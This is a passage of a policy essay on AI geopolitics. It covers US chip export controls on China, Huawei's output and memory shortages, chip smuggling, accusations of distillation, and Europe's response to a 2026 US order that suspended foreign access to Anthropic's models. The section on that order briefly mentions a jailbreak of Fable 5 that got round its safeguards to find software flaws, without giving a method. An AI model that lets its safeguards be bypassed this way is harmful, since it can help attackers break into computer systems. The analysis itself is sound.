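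Miller classes China as having acquired the bomb without nuclear energy because it had no power reactor during its weapons programme. Israel is in the same group, although it secretly built a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium with French help. These are two of Miller's three successful programmes without nuclear energy, and both had substantial foreign assistance. Miller's results are good evidence that power reactors do not usually lead to weapons, but they don't show that refusing other kinds of help would make no difference.

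### Refusing help and withdrawing it

The evidence suggests that withdrawing help affects how fast a determined state builds a bomb more than whether it builds one. Neither Britain nor China gave up, and both had begun working towards a bomb before losing their partners. Exclusion seems to have strengthened Mao's resolve and given British ministers another reason to go ahead. It also delayed both countries, though probably by less time than they had already saved by working with a partner.

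For an undecided state, refusing help from the start could have a larger effect. If Fuhrmann is right, some governments began weapons programmes only because earlier aid had made them affordable. Miller's results suggest this is less likely for aid with power reactors than for training, research equipment or help with enrichment. Refusal also has a drawback that these averages can hide, because a state without a civil programme may build in secret. North Korea did so when it began a reactor that American intelligence did not detect for two years.

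Withdrawing help partway through may be the worst choice for a supplier that wants to prevent a rival programme. Aid can make building a bomb easy enough to be worthwhile for a state that would otherwise have gone without, and the supplier cannot reverse that by leaving. Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing, called the decision to withhold the teaching model a blunder because he thought it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow with no leverage.

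Moscow had used that leverage before withdrawing its help. The Wilson Center notes that China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, while working on its own bomb. In 1958 China did not answer a request to back a nuclear test ban, and in 1959, when asked about the spread of nuclear weapons, it requested the equipment it had been promised. Chinese support was already weakening before the withdrawal, but afterwards Moscow had little left to offer in exchange for it.

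A shared AI institution that expelled a member could end the member's access to computing time, but the member's engineers would keep what they had learned about training large models or testing them for dangerous abilities.

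## Computer embargoes, AI chip controls and China's response

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, and of the memory chips and machinery that Chinese firms would need to make equally good AI chips. Chinese companies have responded by making their own chips, renting or smuggling foreign ones, using each chip more efficiently and training models on the answers of American models. Governments tried to keep computers from rivals long before AI, and two of those attempts had very different results.

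### Two earlier computer embargoes

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate limits on what they sold to the Soviet bloc, including advanced computers. Soviet engineers had designed good machines, but in the late 1960s their government and its Eastern European partners chose to copy IBM's System/360. The copies could run the many programs already written for IBM machines. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its next generation. Each later copy also started from a design IBM had finished years before, and the Soviet bloc had to build it from worse components, so it fell further behind. The embargo was only part of the reason, because Soviet factories also made unreliable parts and had little incentive to improve them.

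India did better with a smaller aim. In the mid-1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer for a research institute, fearing it could help design nuclear weapons or missiles. It later sold India a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting, on strict conditions. The Indian government set up C-DAC, a development centre that finished the PARAM 8000 supercomputer in 1991. India could not make the few very fast processors that a Cray relied on, so the PARAM divided each job among many British processors called transputers, which India could still buy. Programmers had to split their problems into parts that could run side by side, so the PARAM could not fully replace a Cray on every task.

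The Soviet bloc was trying to supply a whole industry, whereas India needed only a few machines and could import the hardest component to make. China's chipmakers are in a position closer to the Soviet bloc's, because the American controls cover both finished chips and much of what goes into them. But the chipmakers have better access to world markets than Soviet factories had, and private customers at home who are willing to pay.

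### What the United States denies

Governments can control chips more easily than most other parts of AI because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share. It also warns that controls give the excluded side a reason to evade them or to build a separate supply chain.

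According to Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), early American restrictions covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended them to all chips above certain performance limits, and it has changed the rules repeatedly since.

| Date | Change in US rules | What Chinese buyers lost or regained |
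|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with refusal as the normal answer | Nvidia's leading chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | Weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to meet the first rules |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Fast memory from South Korean and American makers |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | The main Nvidia chip still on sale to them |
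| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again | The H20, although Beijing then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 | A stronger chip, if both governments approve the sale |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Large amounts of rented computing power |

Nvidia's H200 chip was about 18 months behind the company's best chips when the January rule came out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists the conditions of sale. The US government receives a 25% fee, a third party tests the chips in the United States, and China may receive no more than half as many as American customers buy. The buyers may not use the chips for military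 purposes.

Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s, about three times Nvidia's stock. But Deccan Chronicle reported that Chinese officials had told some technology companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. In November The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* described a senior American official pressing staff to approve sales faster. The Chinese government may therefore now be a larger obstacle to H200 sales than the American government.

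### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compared its production with Nvidia's in an analysis of Huawei's plans up to 2030. The table gives total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same theoretical processing power. The H100 first shipped in 2022.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
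| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading 2026 chip, in trillions of low-precision operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, in millions | 113 | 224 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power, so the total computing power Huawei produces is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The high end of Epoch's range is 6%. The gap is probably larger in practice, because Nvidia's more mature software leaves its chips idle less often.

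The difference in transistor density comes from the controls on machinery. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures most of Huawei's newer chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch expects SMIC's chips to stay about half as dense as those of its Taiwanese competitor TSMC through 2030. Huawei can compensate partly by putting more silicon into each package, but bigger packages are harder to make without defects.

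For now, memory limits Huawei's output more than manufacturing does. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and the remaining 750,000 will use slower memory. Even the 240,000 figure may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

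Huawei redesigned its AI chips around the components it could obtain. The Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. For the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each piece of processor silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because too many large pieces come out defective in SMIC's less mature process. It also split the 950 into two versions. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei aims it at reading users' requests, a stage that depends less on memory speed. Huawei puts its scarce high-bandwidth memory into the 950DT, which developers can use for training and for generating answers. A company would be unlikely to give a newer chip slower memory if it could get enough of the faster kind, so these changes are good evidence that the controls affected Chinese engineering.

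Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950, a system that could join 8,192 of its 950DT chips into one machine. But the one it showed in July 2026 had only 1,024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). A 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so the smaller machine is roughly equal to 500 H100s and the full one would equal about 4,100. Huawei says the system is in large-scale commercial use but doesn't say at what size. It also admits that it cannot meet domestic demand.

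The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has raised the price of AI chips for Chinese buyers. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters report, describes suppliers buying HBM on the grey market at several times the price abroad. The quoted price of Huawei's 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 when it calculated that a leading Nvidia chip did 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At the reported price, Nvidia's advantage would be more than sixfold. Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) reported in November that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own memory.

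Epoch expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly, but not fast enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2028. Nvidia's supply of usable HBM would fall from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory would grow from about three times to nine. Together, these two gaps (11 times nine, or about 100) mean that Huawei's output from Chinese memory alone would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

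### Models on Chinese chips and more efficient training

Chinese developers have used domestic chips more for running models than for training them. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Alibaba and Tencent offered the model on their cloud services within hours of its release.

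Training a model is harder than running one, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks and exchange data constantly. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei chips. This shows that a complete training run on Chinese hardware is possible, although GLM-Image is much smaller than a leading language model. Z.ai's large language models also run on Chinese chips, which is a less demanding test. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on its 950DT systems only in 2027.

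Developers can also reduce how much computing they need. DeepSeek's V4 has up to a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 37 billion of them at each step. DeepSeek trained its earlier V3 model on the H800, a chip whose connections to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the work so that the chips exchanged less data, which fits the theory of directed technical change.

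DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, a figure that critics of the controls often cite. It covers the rental price of the chips for the final training run and leaves out earlier research. American security agencies also object that it omits the cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. American laboratories use many of the same methods as DeepSeek to cut their own costs, so scarcity is not the only reason to save compute.

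### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company can rent machines in another country to use the best American chips without importing them. In November 2025, Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American rules generally allowed this at the time.

The US rule of 16 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips by requiring a licence to send them to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.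 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department thinks smugglers are likely to divert them. The rule is too recent for anyone to measure its effects.

Smuggling has probably supplied a large share of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. It added up the diverted chips reported in indictments and press investigations and allowed for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of Chinese black-market sellers by the estimated sales of each, which gave about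 700,000.

Both calculations depend on guesses. Epoch assumes that investigators detect about 25% of diverted chips, but considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. Two alleged cases account for about 90% of the computing power in its list. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Trade statistics give some separate support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

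During the three months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales to China, smugglers brought in chips worth more than $1 billion, according to the Financial Times. Black-market demand appeared to fall when the ban ended. If it did, some smuggled chips replaced legal imports that the controls had stopped, and counting them as additional computing power would overstate what China gained from smuggling.

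### Training on the answers of American models

Tobin reported in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that Chinese programmers turned to open-weight models, mostly Meta's, when OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. Chinese companies have since released strong open-weight models of their own, which the American government says they built partly by distilling American models.

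In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made this accusation in detail. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies used resellers to hide the origin of their requests, bought subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

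Some of the evidence does not fully support the accusation. The advisory says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after the first version of R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and could have used newer sources for later versions, but not for the original R1. The amount of data is also weak evidence by itself. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens would be a small share, though they could still matter a great deal if they taught a model how to reason through hard problems.

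Reuters published an independent account in November 2026, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. According to NDTV's copy of the report, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to a company short of chips because it pays for a difficult answer once and can use it in training repeatedly.

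People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people who know the Chinese companies' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters found that Chinese policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry but does not direct companies to distil American models. The size of the effect remains uncertain because nobody has published a test comparing the same model trained with and without answers from American models.

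China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common and neutral technique, says American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatens countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Reuters reported that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had been willing to consider acting against intellectual property theft but had made no firm commitment.

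Distillation can help a developer catch up, but it is a poor way to take the lead because it requires a better model to already exist. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could discourage original work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that China could "never get ahead" for this reason (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). His conclusion would follow only if Chinese companies relied entirely on distillation, but they also do their own research.

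### How far a shortage of compute sets developers back

The UN panel estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, a fivefold difference. Better algorithms can make up for missing compute by letting a developer get the same result with fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that such improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a sixth each year.

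Suppose that two developers use equally good algorithms, but one has a fifth of the other's compute. The time that algorithmic progress needs to make up the difference is

ln 5 / ln 6 = 1.61 / 1.79 = 0.9 years

or about 11 months. After that time, the developer with fewer chips can train a model as good as the one its rival can train today. But the rival will have improved its algorithms too, and will still be 11 months ahead. So the shortage causes a lag, and the gap does not close by itself.

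The lag grows more slowly than the compute deficit. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold deficit causes a lag of about 15 months and a 25-fold deficit about 22 months. The lag depends more on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved only threefold a year, a fivefold deficit would cause a lag of nearly 18 months. Growth in compute shortens the lag because both developers reach each level of ability sooner. If algorithms improved at the original rate and both developers also increased their compute 2.5-fold a year, a fivefold deficit would cause a lag of only about seven months.

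A developer with less compute could catch up if its algorithms improved faster than its rival's. If they improved sevenfold a year and the rival's sixfold, it would need about ten years to overcome a fivefold compute deficit. But its algorithms may well improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If they improved only fivefold a year, the developer's lag would grow from 11 months to more than 14 after three years. Distillation and published research counteract this by letting the developer adopt others' discoveries.

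In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent growth in AI models' abilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders assumed. That suggests a developer can make considerable progress with fewer chips. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage could slow the algorithmic progress that is supposed to make up for it.

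The fivefold figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 8% with Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips included. If the American share is still 75%, the 8% figure implies a deficit of about ninefold and a lag of about 15 months. Rented machines reduce the deficit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts foreign cloud services as well as chips in China, puts China's total at 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the method.

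A chip shortage can also limit how many people a country can serve. A company with a fifth of its rival's chips may train a model nearly as good and still be unable to run enough copies for its customers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had this problem in 2026. The Standard reported that one of ByteDance's suppliers doubled deliveries to 100,000 chips, partly by giving up chips reserved for its own use.

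### Self-sufficiency and the American lead

China wanted to make its own chips before the controls were imposed. Its government has spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund for the chip industry, according to Tobin, and its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials within a decade. The argument that the controls sped up this effort depends on how Chinese customers responded to them.

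For years those customers preferred Nvidia. In 2024 about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, while Huawei made only 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By May 2026 Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. For a decade the state had wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but they did so on a large scale only after the supply of Nvidia chips became unreliable.

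Beijing also contributed to the change by discouraging purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them. It may have done so because the controls convinced Chinese officials that the United States could cut off supply again. Lifting the controls might therefore not win back the market. Nvidia's argument for selling to China, that the world's AI should run on American technology, would have been stronger before Beijing started limiting purchases.

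Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese chipmakers have won customers they cannot fully supply. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make. Epoch's later estimate for 2026 is similar. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites a lower range, 1% to 2% of American production. The gap that all three describe existed before the controls, so its size alone does not show what the controls achieved.

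The H200 orders are a better measure of what China lost. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so 2 million of them would have more than twice the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Companies may have ordered more than they expected to receive, and Nvidia could not have supplied them all at once. Still, Chinese developers clearly wanted much more computing power than they could get.

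Economists have tried to separate the effects of export controls from those of other policies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) tracks American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including firms that the controls did not target, so the damage in China extended beyond the listed firms. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value. The study covers export controls in general, and it measures their effects on American firms better than their effects on Chinese ones. Goldberg and colleagues' comparison of China with its Asian neighbours suggests that poorer access to foreign technology held back China's chip manufacturing, though it does not isolate the effect of the 2022 rules.

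This evidence suggests that the controls have both helped and hurt Chinese chipmakers, depending on the product. Blocking finished chips brought them customers, as Napoleon's blockade did for French spinners, but blocking machinery and memory denied them what they needed to supply those customers. Both kinds of control hurt Chinese AI developers, who could buy fewer American chips and had to pay more for Chinese ones. Overall, the controls have probably made China's chip industry larger than it would otherwise have been, while leaving its AI developers with less computing power.

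That balance could change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch expects the performance of each chip to become Huawei's main problem from 2028. In the long term, Huawei plans to address this with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Its first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a much more advanced process.

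## Europe's response to losing frontier models in June 2026

European users lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models overnight on 12 June 2026, after the US government barred foreigners from using them, whereas China had lost access to American chips in stages over several years. Many European researchers and officials took the ban as a reason for Europe to build more of its own AI. But several projects that look like responses had started before the ban, and most of the money for the newer plans is not secured.

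### From the first preview to September

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding software security flaws that the company gave it only to vetted institutions, which could then repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The first recipients were almost all American, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*, an AFP report. Britain's public testing institute was among the few foreign bodies that tested it early. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered the agency access in late May, after EU lobbying.

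On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 was for a smaller group and had some safeguards lifted. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so European customers could still use the service with models one generation behind.

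On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the ban on Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) describes them as major American companies and government agencies in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a German engineer at a listed American company could use the model again, but the ban still applied to unlisted companies in Germany.

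The US government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 around 1 July, less than three weeks after imposing them, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could use Mythos. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the British institute could use. The American order caused only part of this delay, because Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would have. ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, so the EU always had a frontier model to test.

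### How an export rule covered a service hosted in the United States

An export usually crosses a border, but Anthropic's models run on American servers, and their parameters stay there when a user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer. American law also recognises a "deemed export", which occurs when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States. Reddie explains that the order makes sense if using a frontier model counts as receiving controlled technical knowledge. A French programmer using one would then be receiving an export whether in San Francisco or in Paris.

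Lutnick's letter of 26 June explicitly mentions deemed exports, which supports this reading, though Reddie considers it debatable whether existing law clearly allows it. The National Law Review (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Review also warned companies that their own software might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a banned model, without the employee logging in to it.

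The government feared that attackers could break into computer systems using a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon had found the jailbreak in Fable 5, and officials heard about it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall.

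Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But the government's letter contained no specifics, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging the danger.

Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the administration chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use at short notice, and that it never seriously considered the effect on allies. If so, an ally cannot protect its access just by staying on good terms with Washington. Semafor reported that the US secretary of state nevertheless told diplomats to play down talk of an American "kill switch" over AI.

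### Projects that started before the cut-off

On 19 June, a week after the order, the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium as the only winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The competition began before the order and was not a response to it. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* (2026) reports that EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, may use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. In return, it must build an open model with 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. The larger version of DeepSeek's V4, released two months earlier, has several times as many parameters, although parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability.

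Europe can use EuroHPC to train a model that no private European investor has paid for, but publicly owned machines are much less useful to a company that has lost a commercial service. The Decoder's *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models* (2026) summarises a report by German government advisers, who note that most of Germany's AI computing capacity is publicly run. EU state aid rules let companies use it only for pre-commercial research, so a bank that lost Fable 5 could not have moved its daily work there.

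| European measure | When it began | Position after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories, very large computing centres | By July 2025 | In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, with €10 billion of public money |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed shortly before the cut-off | Still a proposal in September; it aims to triple computing capacity in the EU |
| Germany's Next Frontier AI contest | By May 2026 | €125 million over two years, in three stages |
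| EUROPA | Competition already open | Chosen on 19 June |
| German national AI strategy | Task force set up in June 2026 | Draft published on 2 November, without binding funding |

Some of these sums are small. In the German contest, a team that wins all three stages can receive at most €26.5 million. The contest's full €125 million would buy about 3% to 5% of a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, at the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give. Jano Costard, who runs the contest, calls the money a first step towards attracting billions from private investors, according to Calea Europeană's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*.

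The German strategy is more likely to be an effect of the cut-off, although the government may have set up its task force in the first days of June, before the order. DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează* reports that the draft aims for at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030. It would also quadruple the capacity of Germany's AI data centres from its 2025 level and make the government an early customer for European suppliers. But the draft states that its 18 measures are not binding financial decisions, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Německo představilo ambiciózní plán*.

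Private investors may have reacted more than governments. The French company Mistral, Europe's leading model developer, rose in value from $13.7 billion in early 2026 to €21 billion (about $24 billion) in September. It plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold in a year. Fear of another cut-off could have made Mistral more attractive, but investors were also paying much more for American AI companies that had nothing to gain from it.

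Other American allies and partners had national AI programmes before June. Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in 2024. India approved its IndiaAI Mission that year, and Japan began subsidising computing time for its own model developers. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national models. The order could have affected these programmes only through money or targets that governments added later.

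Canada has also moved closer to Europe. The German draft names Canada and France as partners in securing access to leading models. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada to cover AI. The Canadian developer Cohere had already bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April.

### Building models or bargaining for access

European researchers agreed that the cut-off was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint European investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European suppliers, because companies that publish open-weight models today may stop doing so.

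Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He wanted Europe to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Calcara (2026) had given similar advice in April, before the cut-off, saying Europe should secure critical AI inputs and not try to reproduce everything itself.

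A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey its government. Röttger's trade threats matter because they would pressure Washington directly. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada lists what Europe and other middle powers could bargain with, including Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory and Japanese equipment. Dada would also support European attempts at frontier models, with negotiated access as a hedge in case they fail.

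Leicht also prefers bargaining but doubts that economic incentives can restrain an administration that acts quickly and for domestic reasons. He concludes that if frontier models prove decisive and the United States stays unreliable, a country needs its own frontier system, whatever it costs.

Bargaining has had modest results so far. At their June summit, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries and companies access to advanced American models, according to GenAI Community's *The G7 AI Debate Is a Strategic Warning for Europe* (2026). ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is more concrete, but it came late, covers an older version, and helps the EU's cybersecurity experts more than the companies that lost a product.

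### The October argument over leaving the frontier

Three months after the cut-off, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. She still wanted more computing power and some European capabilities for national security, but *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that she gave no figures. The speech was the natural place to announce a European frontier model if the June order had persuaded the Commission to build one, but the new AI projects were for industries such as health, transport and defence.

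Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied on 15 October with an essay calling it a fundamental mistake to leave frontier models to the United States and China. According to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Mensch argues that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions remain available. Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, and he expects AI to add to the bill. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agreed with him, while the head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sided with von der Leyen.

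A commentary in El Español's *Europa y la IA* (2026) points out that Mensch sells the kind of model he says Europe needs. It argues that Europe can avoid depending on one supplier by running open-weight models on its own machines and using several competing providers. Many critical services could use smaller specialised models. The commentary concedes that this would not give Europe control over the next generation of models, which worries Hein, but considers such control unnecessary.

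El Español's other objection, which is harder for Mensch to answer, is that a European model would still need foreign chips, so the United States could hold it back by restricting them. Chips already installed would keep working, though, so a home-built model would be better protected than a hosted American one.

Customers have not rushed to buy European either. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses put performance and speed ahead of independence. The article also mentions cloud agreements that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google in May, but these predate the cut-off and so don't show how firms reacted to it.

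The German search engine Ecosia is a more telling case because it left a European supplier, Mistral, for Chinese models. Its chief executive said the switch halved costs and improved performance, according to DCNews. A company worried only about losing access to American models can also protect itself by using Chinese ones, without creating any demand for a European model.

### Why the shock did not pay for a frontier model

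The decision rule introduced earlier, (1 − p)qV + S > C, helps explain why Europe built so little despite its alarm. Suppose the June order lowered Europe's estimate of p, the chance of continued access, from 0.9 to 0.6. With V at 100 and q at 0.6, the benefit of having a home-built model quadruples from 6 to 24. But if building costs 80, Europe still won't build unless owning the model is worth more than 56 for other reasons, such as prestige or bargaining power.

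A cheap partial system, by contrast, becomes worth building after the shock. One that costs 5 and is 0.3 times as good as the shared version was worth only 3 before, but is worth 12 afterwards. On these assumptions, a loss of trust leads governments to arrange to run open-weight models and secure a second supplier, while frontier training stays out of reach. Fable 5's return after less than three weeks probably restored some trust.

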